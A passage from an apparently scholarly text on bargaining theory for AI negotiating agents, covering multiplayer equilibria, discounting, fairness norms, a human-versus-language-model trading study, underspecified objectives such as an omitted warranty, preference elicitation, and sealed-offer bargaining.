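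This is only one equilibrium among many, although it looks like a natural extension of the result for two agents. Binmore and colleagues describe an example by the economist Avner Shaked in which any division is an equilibrium if the discount factor is at least 1/2. Shaked never published the example. According to Carvalho's *Multiplayer Bargaining with Delayed Agreement* (2015), John Sutton credited him with it in 1986, and Herrero had proved the result for three players in a thesis a year earlier.

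Take an extreme division, in which the owner's agent gets all 60 and the other two get nothing. The agents' plans work like this:

1. Each agent proposes the division that the current plan prescribes, and accepts any offer worth at least as much to it as waiting a round for that division.
2. If a proposer asks for more than the plan gives it, the plan changes at once. One of the other agents that the proposal leaves with less than 30 now gets the whole 60 in the next round.
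3. If anyone asks for too much under the new plan, rule 2 applies again.

The buyer's agent might try to avoid the original plan by proposing 20 for everyone. The seller's agent can credibly refuse, even though it would have received nothing under that plan. Because the proposal gives the seller's agent less than 30, rule 2 can select that agent for the reward. By refusing, it gets 60 a round later, which is worth 54 now, and it prefers that to 20. The buyer's agent therefore gains nothing from the proposal.

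Offering the seller's agent more doesn't help the buyer's agent. If the buyer's agent offers it 58 and splits the remaining 2 with the owner's agent, the owner's agent is offered less than 30, so it refuses and gets the reward. Whenever the buyer's agent keeps something for itself, the other two share less than 60, and at least one of them gets less than 30. The discount factor has to be at least 1/2 so that the reward of 60 is worth at least 30 after a round's delay. With a discount factor of 0.4, the reward would be worth only 24, and the buyer's agent could offer the other two 25 each and keep 10.

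The reward must also be credible. If it goes to the owner's agent, the seller's agent proposes next and has to offer the owner's agent the entire surplus. The seller's agent might prefer to keep 10 and offer 50. But that offer would leave the buyer's agent with nothing, which would make the buyer's agent the next to be rewarded, so it would refuse. The seller's agent would still end up with nothing, so it has no reason to depart from the plan.

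The same plans cannot work with two agents, because a proposer then has only one other agent to win over. The buyer's agent could offer the seller's agent slightly more than 54, which is more than any reward in the next round could be worth, and keep almost 6. Shaked and Sutton's proof starts from that guaranteed 6 and raises it step by step until only one division is left. With three agents, the buyer's agent would have to offer more than 54 to each of the other two, which is impossible with only 60 to divide, so it has no guaranteed minimum from which the proof could start. Adding more agents lets the plans work at lower discount factors. With four, three agents share what the proposer doesn't keep, so one of them always gets less than 20, and a discount factor of one third is enough.

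Three companies' agents seem unlikely to settle on an arrangement in which one takes everything, because they would all need the same expectations about who gets rewarded for refusing what. The arrangement is simple, however, since an agent only has to remember which of four plans is in force: the original division or one of three rewards. The same argument also supports less extreme divisions, such as 30, 20 and 10 in any order, and this matters more than the extreme case.

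The way a protocol collects replies also affects which outcomes are possible. In the version that Carvalho studies, the agents vote on each proposal at the same time. Hans Haller noticed in 1986 that any division is then an equilibrium, however impatient the agents are. Each voter expects the other to reject an unplanned proposal, so its own vote changes nothing. Carvalho adds equilibria in which the agents agree only in some later round. For example, they might all wait until round 11 for an equal split, which reduces the value of each agent's share from 20 to about 7.

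There is even an equilibrium in which the agents never agree, because each demands everything for itself and accepts nothing less. A protocol that collects replies one at a time would rule out this equilibrium. If the first agent has already accepted, the second knows that its reply decides the outcome, and it would accept any positive share rather than get nothing.

### Two agents and an open price

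Two agents can face the same problem if neither loses anything by delay. With both discount factors equal to 1, Rubinstein's formula for the first proposer's share becomes 0/0. If the seller's agent insists on 90 in every round, the buyer's agent can only postpone paying 90 by refusing, and the seller's agent loses nothing by turning down a lower offer. The same reasoning works for any price from 40 to 100. A programmer who leaves time out of a payoff formula has in effect chosen a discount factor of 1. If only one side's programmer does this, there is again only one outcome, but that side gets the entire surplus.

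A very small cost of delay can have the same effect, because money comes in whole cents. The earlier example used a loss of 10% per day, but ordinary interest rates are far lower. Van Damme, Selten and Winter (1989), in *Alternating Bid Bargaining with a Smallest Money Unit*, calculated how large a sum the problem can affect when both parties lose only 10% a year in interest by waiting.

| Time between offers | Largest sum for which any division is an equilibrium |
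|---|---|
| One day | $36.50 |
| One hour | $876 |
| One minute | About $52,600 |
| One second | About $3.2 million |

The limit in each row is the sum on which waiting one round costs one cent, the smallest amount by which an offer can change. Agents that exchange an offer every second could therefore settle most commercial contracts at any price in the range, with neither having a reason to depart from its plan.

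For larger sums, the figures in the table also limit the gap between an agent's best and worst equilibrium payoffs. On a contract worth $1 million, the gap is at most $36.50 with daily offers but could be as much as $52,600 with an offer every minute. The gap closes as the smallest unit of money shrinks.

The effect of a deadline also changes when prices are in whole cents. If prices can take any value, a distant deadline hardly affects the deal. With whole cents and sufficiently fast offers, the agent that makes the last proposal should in theory get almost everything, whether the limit is ten turns or ten million. In the last round, it can keep all but a cent. One round earlier, it refuses anything worse than that because waiting costs it less than a cent, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

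Van Damme and colleagues presume that neither a cent nor a minute's interest would influence real people. They object that Rubinstein's model includes one negligible quantity, the interest, but leaves out another that can cancel its effect. They think a theorist should include both or neither. Software could keep track of both, but the language models tested so far probably would not. Liang and Xu's agents hardly responded even to a moderate difference in patience, so a loss of less than a cent is unlikely to guide them to a particular price.

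Many outcomes are also possible when the agents each make one demand at the same time. In a game Nash published in 1953, both parties get what they demand if the demands are compatible, and otherwise both get their disagreement payoffs. If the buyer's agent demands a gain of 15 and the seller's agent demands 45, the price is 85, and neither can improve its result by asking for more or less. Every other price between 40 and 100 is also an equilibrium. There is also an equilibrium in which both agents demand the whole 60 and make no deal.

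Nash's remedy was to assume that the parties share a little uncertainty about the size of the surplus. Asking for one more unit slightly raises the risk that the demands are incompatible, by the same amount whichever agent asks. In a 45–15 split, the seller's agent has 45 to lose and the buyer's agent only 15. If the seller's agent is just willing to stay at 45, the buyer's agent has good reason to ask for more than 15. Both want to stop at the same point only when each gets 30. Binmore and colleagues show more generally that, as the uncertainty shrinks, every equilibrium with some chance of agreement approaches Nash's solution. However, equilibria in which both sides demand too much can survive, and the remedy requires both agents to have the same uncertainty.

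Parties that already do business with each other can also affect one another's income while they negotiate. For instance, a supplier might slow deliveries under the old contract, and its customer might pay late. In *Perfect equilibria in a negotiation model*, Busch and Wen (1995) studied this kind of bargaining between two fully informed, rational parties. They found that agreement can be delayed, and that the length of the delay depends on the payoffs from the parties' actions during the talks rather than on the discount factor. Some of these games still have only one equilibrium, in which the parties agree immediately.

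The last source of multiple equilibria is an unusual way of discounting delayed gains. A bias towards the present leaves a single equilibrium, but Schweighofer-Kodritsch found that what he calls a near-future bias can create many. For example, an agent might count a gain at its full value now, at 95% next round and at 50% the round after that. Judged from now, the second round of waiting removes almost half of the value. But the agent applies the same percentages afresh each round, so once it reaches the second wait, that wait removes only 5%.

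An opponent can take advantage of this. If a refusal would lead to a deal two rounds later, the agent would accept half of that deal's payoff today to avoid the wait. The threat of a two-round wait is believable because, when the next round comes, the agent will be willing to wait once more. The resulting equilibria can include real delays, during which both sides gradually raise their offers. A written brief might produce the bias by accident. The instruction "One more round is no problem, but two would be serious" has this effect if a language model rereads it at the start of every round.

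### Ways back to a single outcome

Removing the vetoes is one way to deal with Shaked's example. In a 1989 model by David Baron and John Ferejohn, the proposer is chosen at random in each round, and a proposal passes with two votes out of three. If the agents' strategies don't depend on what happened in earlier rounds, the proposer offers one agent a third of the surplus multiplied by the discount factor and offers the other nothing. With a surplus of 60 and a discount factor of 0.9, the proposer keeps 42 and its partner gets 18. The partner accepts because if it refused, it would get 20 on average in the next round, which is worth 18 now.

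The objectives don't settle which of the two agents is left with nothing. People in laboratory experiments also often make quite different offers. Herings, Meshalkin and Predtetchinski, in *Subgame perfect equilibria in majoritarian bargaining* (2018), asked whether rational players might make such offers too, and found that subgame perfect equilibrium allows a much wider range of proposals than Baron and Ferejohn's. Majority voting gives the first proposer some protection because the proposer needs only one other vote. It can offer slightly more than 54 for that vote and keep almost 6, as in the game with two agents.

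A more successful remedy is to let an agent take its share and leave as soon as it accepts, even if others refuse theirs. The rest continue to bargain over what is left. Krishna and Serrano (1996), in *Multilateral Bargaining*, used this rule to extend the alternating-offers model to any number of players. The rewards in Shaked's example relied on one agent being able to block an offer that another liked, which this rule prevents.

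The equilibrium for the three companies follows from the result for two. Suppose the buyer's agent offers z to each of the others, and the owner's agent accepts and leaves. If the seller's agent refuses, it makes the next proposal to the buyer's agent, with 60 − z left to divide. It would get (60 − z)/1.9 as the first proposer of two, which is worth 0.9(60 − z)/1.9 now. Setting this equal to z gives z = 54/2.8 = 19.29. The buyer's agent keeps 21.43 and the other two get 19.29 each. These shares are closer to equal than 22.14, 19.93 and 17.93, and they approach a third each as delay reduces the value of a deal by less.

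After the owner's agent leaves with its 19.29, the other two divide the remaining 40.71 as they would have if they had bargained over it alone from the start. Game theorists call this property consistency, and Krishna and Serrano use it to connect their procedure to the axiomatic theory that Nash began. Suh and Wen (2003), in *Multi-Agent Bilateral Bargaining and the Nash Bargaining Solution*, get a single equilibrium from a chain of two-party talks. In each session, one party leaves with an agreed share and the other goes on to the next.

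Early exit is not always practical. The data owner's share comes out of a surplus that doesn't exist until the buyer and seller have also agreed. If the owner leaves with 19.29 before then, someone has to advance the money and bear the loss if the remaining talks fail.

Private offers can also allow several outcomes even when players may leave with partial agreements. Baliga and Serrano (2001), in *Multilateral Negotiations with Private Side-Deals*, found several equilibrium outcomes when each responder was told only its own share. They mention negotiations in which a claimant may settle separately with several defendants because each is liable for the full damages. Their article *Multilateral bargaining with imperfect information* (1995) studied a related procedure in which the whole proposal became public only after the responses. There was one agreement when the players discounted the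 future heavily and many when they were patient. Software agents often communicate through separate channels, so a designer who relies on early exit should also show everyone the full proposal before they reply.

Theorists often get a single outcome by assuming that strategies don't depend on history, which leads to the division of 37%, 33% and 30%. Binmore and colleagues mention that the same result follows from assuming instead that a small change in behaviour can't make the players' expectations about the future jump. Shaked's example violates this assumption, because a proposer that asks for one cent too much changes who gets the entire surplus.

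A developer could make an agent satisfy this assumption by deleting its record of earlier rounds. But the agent's principal couldn't be sure that the other companies did the same, and a language model normally sees the full transcript of the talks. An agent without a memory also couldn't learn from earlier offers, a serious drawback when the agents don't know each other's objectives.

Strategies that ignore history do not ensure an efficient deal either. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023) studied talks in which each party can declare, before every round, that it will reject any proposal below a chosen threshold, and the declaration binds with a known probability. When everyone has to consent, there is always an inefficient equilibrium, even if strategies depend only on the current situation. There is also an efficient one only if declarations are likely enough to bind and the group is small enough.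 Under any majority rule, even one that requires a large majority, every equilibrium is efficient. The result seems relevant to agents with fixed limits in their code, because such limits are easy to declare and hard to withdraw.

### Agents that disagree about fairness

A shared norm can determine which division the agents agree on without any change to the protocol. If the three companies' agents all expect an equal split, Shaked's plans make 20 each an equilibrium, and no agent can gain by asking for more. The norm works through the agents' expectations of each other, so it doesn't have to appear in the payoff formula. Language models have tended towards equal shares in tests, and that tendency might act as such a norm.

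But the agents have to apply the same norm, and fairness has more than one reasonable definition. Nash's rule and the egalitarian rule give the same price when both utilities are linear, but with the square-root buyer, Nash's rule gives 80 and the egalitarian rule gives 47.3. If the seller's agent accepts only 80 and the buyer's agent accepts only 47.3, they will never agree, although every price between the two would leave both better off than no deal.

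Stastny and colleagues examined this problem in AI agents that learn by repeated play in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021). They describe a norm with a welfare function, a formula that scores an outcome for the group as a whole. They define normative disagreement as a difference over which principle should select among deals that benefit everyone. Much of the earlier research on cooperation between learning agents used games with only one cooperative outcome, so this disagreement couldn't arise. It becomes an obstacle in bargaining problems where the parties' positions are asymmetric. Stastny and colleagues were concerned that developers would train their agents separately, so that each agent would settle on a norm before meeting the others.

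In several learning environments, agents with a fixed norm had difficulty bargaining when the norms conflicted. Agents that could adapt to a different norm did better, but others could exploit them by choosing their own norms strategically. For example, a seller's agent could present itself as utilitarian, and a buyer's agent that always adapted would then pay 99.75. A developer could limit the loss by restricting its agent to a short list of acceptable norms, but the other side would still have a reason to claim whichever norm on the list suited it best.

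Bargaining research has since turned largely to language models, which learn ideas about fairness from human writing before anyone gives them an objective. This may reduce the problem, because models from different companies have learned from much of the same text. But their habits still differ, as those of GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro did in Liang and Xu's tests.

### Trading chips in groups of three

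In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), Qian, Zhu and colleagues gave people, language models and purpose-built programs the same objectives and compared how they traded. Three players each started with ten chips of every colour, in games with two, three or four colours. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone. Each player had a private value for every other colour, drawn at random between 10 cents and $1. The players took turns, and each made three proposals to exchange chips of one colour for chips of another. The other two replied at the same time, and if both accepted, one was picked at random to make the trade.

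The objective in this game is complete, because a player's payoff is the increase in the value of its chips, but it doesn't settle the terms of a trade. If one player values blue chips at 20 cents each and another values them at 90 cents, moving two blue chips from the first to the second creates $1.40 of surplus. If the second player gives two green chips in return, the first gains 60 cents and the second gains 80 cents. If it gives three, the first gains $1.10 and the second gains 30 cents. Both trades benefit both players and create the same total surplus.

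The researchers recruited 216 people in the United States and paid them their gains in dollars. They then repeated all 144 of the groups' games with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Bayesian agents as the players, keeping the same starting chips and values. A Bayesian agent keeps a list of the values the other players might have, rules out those that conflict with the players' replies, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. Each group had only one type of player.

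Qian and colleagues considered an exact equilibrium intractable, so they compared each group's total gain to the most it could have achieved with full information and without making anyone worse off.

| Type of player | Share of the highest possible gain | How they traded |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74–80%, depending on the number of colours | Demanding proposals, which others often rejected |
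| Language models | Up to 62% with three colours | Cautious, generous proposals, which others usually accepted |
| People | 59% with three colours | Proposals in line with fairness norms, rejected more often than the models' |

People and language models achieved similar totals in quite different ways. They might do badly together, since each would face offers and refusals it wasn't used to, but the experiment couldn't show this because it never paired people with models. Reporting only the totals would make the two seem more interchangeable than they may be.

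The Bayesian agents also drew careful conclusions from every reply and played against agents that reasoned the same way, so their higher totals don't show that selfish proposals are good for a group in general. The language models date from 2024 and are well behind current ones. Qian and colleagues also tried two newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but neither could reliably propose valid trades in this game.

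The results are better evidence of how agents find worthwhile trades than of how they choose among many equilibria. The totals don't show how the players divided the gains, and the players' private values also made efficient trade harder. No one could veto the whole deal, because each exchange needed only one partner. To test Shaked's example, researchers would give three agents known values, a stated discount factor and the power to block any agreement. They could then suggest a different division at the start of each negotiation, such as 30, 20 and 10 in various orders, while keeping the objectives the same. If the final shares followed the suggestion, the agents' expectations would be determining the terms, but if the shares stayed close to 20 each regardless, the models would be following a norm that didn't come from their objectives.

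## Objectives that leave something out

In Shaked's example, each of the three agents could rank every deal, and the terms were undetermined only because of what the agents expected of one another. Principals often give their agents an incomplete ranking. An objective is underspecified if it doesn't determine how the agent should rank or weigh some of the deals it may face. Four kinds of gap in an objective affect the deal differently.

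| What is missing | What the principal wrote | Effect on the deal |
|---|---|---|
| How much better one deal is than another | "We prefer A to B and B to C" | Nash's formula has no numbers to multiply, so something else has to select the deal |
| The weights between issues | "Price and early delivery both matter" | The agent cannot rank some deals, and its defaults or the protocol decide |
| A whole issue | Nothing about a warranty | The agent gives the issue away for almost nothing |
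| The cost of delay | Nothing about time | In theory, almost any price in the range can be an equilibrium |

If a programmer forgets to include an issue in a payoff formula, that issue has a weight of zero, and forgetting the cost of delay amounts to setting the discount factor to 1. The formula still ranks every deal, so nothing alerts the agent to the omission. A language model can notice that its brief omits something, but it may then fall back on its own habits, such as settling early, as Liang and Xu's agents did.

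### Rankings without numbers

People probably find it easier to rank deals than to score them. *Negotiation strategies for agents with ordinal preferences* (Hazon, Erlich and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason to build agents that work from rankings alone.

Suppose the principals in the running example provide only rankings. The buyer prefers lower prices, the seller prefers higher ones, and both want a deal. To use a rule such as Nash's, a programmer has to attach numbers to these rankings, and many sets of numbers fit. One choice is the money gains, 100 − p for the buyer and p − 40 for the seller. Another is (100 − p)²/60 for the buyer and 60 minus that amount for the seller.

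| Price | Buyer's and seller's numbers, first version | Buyer's and seller's numbers, second version |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 and 0 | 60 and 0 |
| 57.6 | 42.4 and 17.6 | 30 and 30 |
| 70 | 30 and 30 | 15 and 45 |
| 100 | 0 and 60 | 0 and 60 |

Both versions rank the prices correctly, and in both the two numbers add up to 60 at every price. A rule that uses only the numbers therefore has to select the same pair in both versions, for example 30 and 30. That pair corresponds to a price of 70 in the first version and 57.6 in the second, although the principals rank the prices the same way in both.

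The same problem affects every price strictly between 40 and 100. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1969 that no acceptable rule for two agents can depend on rankings alone. Safra and Samet, in *An Ordinal Solution to Bargaining Problems with Many Players*, sketch his proof and list the only four solutions that depend on rankings alone: the agents make no deal, the buyer gets the full 60, the seller gets the full 60, or both do, which is impossible. Nash's solution avoids the problem because his utility functions also describe choices between gambles. An agent could still propose 70 because it is the middle of the price range, but the agent would then be using distances in money, which the rankings don't contain.

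With three agents, rankings can be enough. Shapley found a rule for this case, which the economist Martin Shubik published in 1982. Suppose the buyer, the seller and the data owner divide 60 and get nothing without a deal. The Shapley-Shubik rule works like this:

1. Find an amount for each agent such that any two of the amounts use up the whole surplus when the remaining agent gets 0. Each amount is 30.
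2. Three times 30 is 90, more than the agents have. Repeat the step with 30 in place of 0. Any two of the new amounts plus 30 must come to 60, so each is 15.
3. Keep repeating the step with the latest amounts. The results are 22.5, 18.75, 20.6 and so on, and they converge to 20.

Each step of the Shapley-Shubik rule depends only on which combinations of payoffs are efficient, and that doesn't change when a programmer attaches different numbers to the same rankings. If the buyer's utility is the square root of its gain, Nash's solution for three agents gives it 12 and the others 24 each, while the Shapley-Shubik rule still gives everyone 20. With two agents, the same procedure never settles on a division. It assigns each agent 60 when the other gets 0, then 0 when the other gets 60, and keeps alternating between those amounts.

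Safra and Samet extended the construction to more than three agents. Several sets of amounts may then meet the condition at each step, so they take each agent's lowest or highest amount across those sets. Other efficient and symmetric rules for three agents also rely on rankings alone, but Kıbrıs (2004), in *Nash Bargaining in Ordinal Environments*, showed that only the Shapley-Shubik rule also satisfies a weakened version of Nash's independence axiom. Vidal-Puga (2015), in *A non-cooperative approach to the ordinal Shapley-Shubik rule*, supports the rule with a game of two-party offers among three agents. The game's subgame perfect equilibrium approaches the rule's outcome as the agents get more time to agree.

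### A protocol that needs only rankings

Two agents whose objectives only rank the possible deals can still reach a determinate outcome if the protocol supplies what the objectives lack. The economist Nejat Anbarci proposed a protocol in which the parties take turns offering a deal from a finite list, and neither may offer a deal that has already been offered. If they refuse every other deal, they accept the last one left. Hazon, Sarit Kraus and colleagues analysed this protocol for agents that know each other's rankings, rank no two deals equally, and prefer any deal to none.

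One of their examples has six possible deals, here labelled A to F, and the buyer's agent makes the first offer.

| | 1st choice | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | A | B | C | D | E | F |
| Seller | F | D | E | A | C | B |

The seller's agent receives the first, third and fifth offers and can refuse all three, so it can avoid its three worst deals, A, C and B. The buyer's agent receives the second and fourth offers and can avoid its two worst, E and F. That leaves D, the only equilibrium outcome. If the seller's agent makes the first offer instead, it has two refusals and the buyer's agent has three, and the outcome is A. Making the first offer is a disadvantage here because it leaves the agent with one fewer refusal.

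Small changes to a ranking can have large effects. Suppose the seller swaps two deals in the middle of its list, so that A is third and E is fourth, and the buyer's agent again goes first. Both sides now want to avoid E. The buyer's agent proposes E first, and the seller's agent has to use a refusal on a deal that neither of them wanted. The seller's agent uses its two remaining refusals to block B and C, the buyer's agent blocks D and F, and the outcome is A. The swap gives the buyer its first choice instead of its fourth.

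In general, the outcome is a deal that could also be found by going down both rankings one place at a time until a deal has appeared in both. Sometimes two deals reach that point at once, as A and D do in the table, and then the order of play can determine which one is the outcome.

In Hazon and colleagues' study, 150 people recruited through computer science programmes used this protocol to choose one of seven cities for a company retreat. When people negotiated with each other, the equilibrium city was the most common result in eight of ten problems, even though they mostly skipped the long series of refusals and proposed a compromise after an offer or two. A program that followed the equilibrium strategy did better than people in the same role in seven of the ten problems, by 0.3 to 1.1 places in the ranking. In the other three, the difference was not significant.

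The protocol is easy to use, but the list of deals now has to supply the information that the rankings leave out. If the list contains prices of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, each agent can refuse two, and they end up at 70. If the seller's company writes the list as 60, 80, 85, 90 and 95, the same rankings lead to 85. Two principals who want to rely on rankings therefore have to agree on the list first, which may be as hard as agreeing on the price.

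### Weights that nobody stated

Now suppose the buyer's brief mentions both price and early delivery but not how much a week is worth. From the context, the agent can work out only that a week is worth somewhere between 1 and 8. Its objective is then a set of utility functions, one for each possible value w:

U = 100 − p + w × (weeks early).

The agent can be sure one deal is better than another only if the first is better under every function in the set. Each week still costs the seller 2.

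| Deal | Price | Weeks early | Buyer's gain if w = 1 | If w = 4.5 | If w = 8 | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 74 | 1 | 27 | 30.5 | 34 | 32 |
| C | 79 | 2 | 23 | 30 | 37 | 35 |

The agent can rule out a price of 80 with delivery one week early, because B is better at every value of w. But it can't rank A, B and C. A is the buyer's best deal if a week is worth less than 4, B if it is worth between 4 and 5, and C if it is worth more than 5.

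The choice then depends on something other than the objective. An agent that looks at the worst case chooses A, one that averages over the possible values chooses B, and one that looks at the best case chooses C. A programmer may pick one of these defaults without much thought. With a language model, nobody explicitly picks one, and two models with the same brief could choose differently.

The buyer's agent could instead refuse to switch unless a new deal is better at every value. The outcome then depends on which deal is offered first. If the seller's agent opens with C, the buyer's agent stays with C, because neither A nor B is better at every value, and the seller gains 35. If A is offered first, the buyer's agent stays with A and the seller gains 30.

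In the running example, a week is actually worth 6, so C is the best of the three for both principals. The agent wouldn't need the exact figure to do better than A. If the brief stated that a week is worth at least 3, the agent could offer to pay 2.5 more for each week of earlier delivery, and both sides would gain regardless of the exact value. *Mediation with incomplete information*, by Sarabando, Dias and Vetschera, studies the related problem of how to help two negotiators reach an efficient deal when the parameters of their value functions are only partly known.

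### The warranty nobody mentioned

Suppose the service normally comes with a warranty that is worth 15 to the buyer and costs the seller 5. The usual value of 100 and cost of 40 include the warranty, so without it the service is worth 85 and costs 35. The buyer's principal forgets to mention the warranty and writes only "as cheap as possible, and never more than 100".

| Offer | Score under the agent's objective | Buyer's actual gain | Seller's gain |
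|---|---|---|---|
| 70 with the warranty | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 67 without it | 33 | 18 | 32 |
| 69 without it | 31 | 16 | 34 |

The buyer's agent prefers either of the lower prices to the normal contract. Its objective gives a clear answer here, as it did not for A, B and C, but the answer is wrong, because the principal loses 12 or 14 and the total surplus falls from 60 to 50. Even the price limit no longer protects the buyer, because without the warranty any price above 85 is worse than no deal.

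In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied this kind of error in a general model. A person cares about several attributes of the world, but the agent's objective covers only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so more of one eventually means less of another. If the agent's optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the agent could still trade some of it for more of an attribute that the objective covers.

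The paper also identifies two conditions under which the damage has no limit: loosely, pushing any attribute far enough makes the world either impossible or bad for the person, and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This buyer can lose at most 15 from a missing warranty, because the seller can't provide less than no warranty. A clause that makes the buyer liable for the seller's losses has no such natural limit.

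Their model has a single agent and no counterparty. In bargaining, the counterparty partly decides which omitted issues get worse terms. If a warranty cost the seller nothing, the seller's agent would have no reason to remove it, and the buyer might keep it by luck. But a seller's agent that notices the buyer's agent ignoring the warranty may next try offering worse payment terms and fewer support hours to see whether it ignores those too.

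People face the same problem with contracts, which can't cover every contingency. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a misspecified objective to an incomplete contract and points out that human contracts rely on more than their text. For example, a purchasing manager whose boss asks for a low price knows from law, custom and common sense that the boss still wants a warranty. The paper proposes research on AI that can fill gaps in the same way. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the comparison to language models and concludes that incomplete contracts are unavoidable for AI systems.

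Language models seem better placed than a price formula to fill such gaps, because their training data includes many contracts and complaints about missing warranties. A model can learn from these that buyers usually want a warranty, but not how much this buyer would pay for one. A prompt that stresses a low price may also keep the model from using what it learned.

### Asking, averaging and deferring

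The obvious remedy is to ask the principal, but too many questions defeat the purpose of having an agent. Baarslag and Kaisers (2017), in *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, give a rule for when a question is worthwhile. The value of a question is

(average payoff of the best plan after the answer) − (payoff of the best plan now),

and the agent should ask only if this exceeds the cost of bothering the user.

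In the delivery example, suppose that every value of a week from 1 to 8 is equally likely and the seller would accept A, B or C. If the agent doesn't ask the principal for the exact value, its best choice is B, which yields 30.5 on average. If it does ask, it can pick the best of the three deals for that value, which yields about 31.8 on average. Asking is therefore worth about 1.3, and the principal should prefer not to be asked if the time spent answering is worth more than that.

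Baarslag and Kaisers also account for the chance that the other side refuses. In their example, an agent trades energy with a neighbour on behalf of a user named Alice. Deal x is worth 0.7 to her, and deal y is worth between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75. The agent can offer one deal and, if the neighbour refuses, the other, so it plans to offer y first. It could ask Alice whether y is worth more than 0.75. If she says yes, the plan stays the same, but if she says no, y is worth only 0.625 on average, and offering x first is better by 0.075. The order matters only if the neighbour would accept either deal. If the chance of acceptance is 0.8 for each, and Alice has a ½ chance of saying no, asking her is worth ½ × 0.075 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.024. If x were worth 0.6, asking would be worth nothing, because the agent would offer y first whatever she said.

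In *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, Baarslag and Gerding let the agent decide at every stage of the talks how much more to ask its user. They tested this rule in three negotiation scenarios from a 2012 competition, with 258 possible questions. When each question reduced utility only slightly, the agent asked many and did almost as well as one with perfect knowledge of its user. It also beat agents that asked a fixed number of questions chosen to reduce uncertainty as much as possible, because much of what those agents learned concerned deals that were unlikely to happen. Once each question took away about 6% of the highest possible utility, asking was no longer significantly better than not asking. The simulated opponent only accepted or refused offers, so the tests don't show how well the rule works against an opponent that makes its own.

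An agent can also bargain without resolving its uncertainty. In *Querying User Preferences in Automated Negotiation*, Magra, Baarslag and Spreij represent the user's preferences as a utility function with unknown parameters and give the agent a prior belief about them. If the only unknown is the value of a week and the agent maximises the average of the possible utilities, it bargains as if the principal had stated 4.5. This completes the objective without taking any of the principal's time, but whoever wrote the prior has in effect chosen the weight. Here, that weight leads the agent to choose B when the buyer would have preferred C.

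Neither method helps with the warranty if the agent has no variable for it. The agent can't calculate the value of asking about an issue missing from its model. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest holding everything the objective omits at its current level. The principal could write, for example, "negotiate the price and leave all other terms as they are in our standard contract". The agent would then reject the offer of 67 without a warranty. It would also reject that offer for a buyer to whom the warranty is worth only 1, although both sides would gain from dropping it. The instruction also requires a sensible starting point. If the starting point is the seller's standard contract and that contract excludes a warranty, keeping its terms fixed leaves the buyer without one.

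They also suggest letting the principal revise the objective as the work proceeds. In their model, this guarantees improvement if the principal always names the attributes it currently cares about most, the agent wastes nothing, and changes are slow compared with the revisions. The last condition is hard to meet when software can conclude a contract in seconds. A principal can meet it by letting the agent negotiate draft terms but not sign them.

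Deferring in this way can work even for issues that nobody thought to list, because a principal who reads a draft may notice that the warranty has disappeared. Choosing among A, B and C is also easier than stating the value of a week in the abstract. But deferring delays the deal, and the other side may withdraw or change its offer in the meantime. The principal also has to read carefully, and few will do that for thousands of small supply contracts.

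### Does it matter which efficient deal the agents choose?

Much of this indeterminacy is arguably harmless. If all the deals that an agent can't rank are efficient, choosing any of them wastes nothing. This is a good argument when two divisions of the same company trade with each other, since one division's loss is the other's gain. It may also hold for firms that regularly buy from and sell to each other, if the gains and losses roughly cancel over time.

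When the agents have separate principals, the choice still moves value from one principal to the other, as any change in price between 40 and 100 does. The losses may not even out over many deals, because the side that writes the list of options, makes the first offer or has learned the other agent's defaults can benefit from the same gap every time.

The argument also assumes that the agents can recognise an efficient deal. The contract at 67 without a warranty gives both agents a higher score than the contract at 70 with one, so their objectives rank the first as efficient and the second as inefficient. But the contract without a warranty loses 10 of the 60 that the principals could have shared, measured by what they want.

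Some omissions are too small to be worth fixing. If a week's delivery is worth 6, deals A, B and C are worth 30, 32 and 33 to the buyer, so it loses at most 3 by leaving out the weight if the agents choose among these deals. It loses 12 or more by leaving out the warranty, and could in theory lose almost the whole surplus by leaving out the cost of delay. A principal with little time should therefore make sure the brief covers every important issue before refining the weights.

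## Objectives the other side cannot see

An agent can be wrong about what its own principal wants, as with the forgotten warranty, and it usually knows even less about what the other side wants. Most of the calculations so far assumed that both agents knew the service was worth 100 to the buyer and cost the seller 40. In practice, a buyer's agent rarely knows the seller's cost, and it has good reason not to reveal how much its own principal would pay. When both sides withhold this information, they can miss deals that would have benefited both.

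### Sealed offers

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analysed a protocol in which the buyer and the seller each submit one sealed offer. In a standard version, they trade at the price halfway between the two offers if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask. Suppose that the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that each party knows only its own number.

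Honest offers would be v and c, but both sides do better by shading them. In one equilibrium, the offers are

buyer's bid = (2/3)v + 1/12

seller's ask = (2/3)c + 1/4.

A buyer with a value of 1 bids 0.75 and trades with 75% of sellers. If it bid 0.76, it would pay 0.005 more in each of those trades, which costs it 0.00375 on average. It would also trade with another 1.5% of sellers and gain about 0.25 from each, which adds 0.00375 on average. These cancel out, so it has no reason to change its bid.

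When values and costs run from 0 to 1, the bid reaches the ask only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. If they run from 0 to 100 instead, a seller with a cost of 40 can trade only with a buyer whose value is at least 65.

| Buyer's value | Buyer's bid | Seller's ask | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75.0 | 51.7 | Deal at 63.3 |
| 70 | 55.0 | 51.7 | Deal at 53.3 |
| 60 | 48.3 | 51.7 | No deal, and a surplus of 20 is lost |

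Let d be the difference v − c. For positive d, its probability density is 1 − d. If the agents always traded when v exceeded c, the average surplus would be

∫₀¹ d(1 − d) dd = 1/6.

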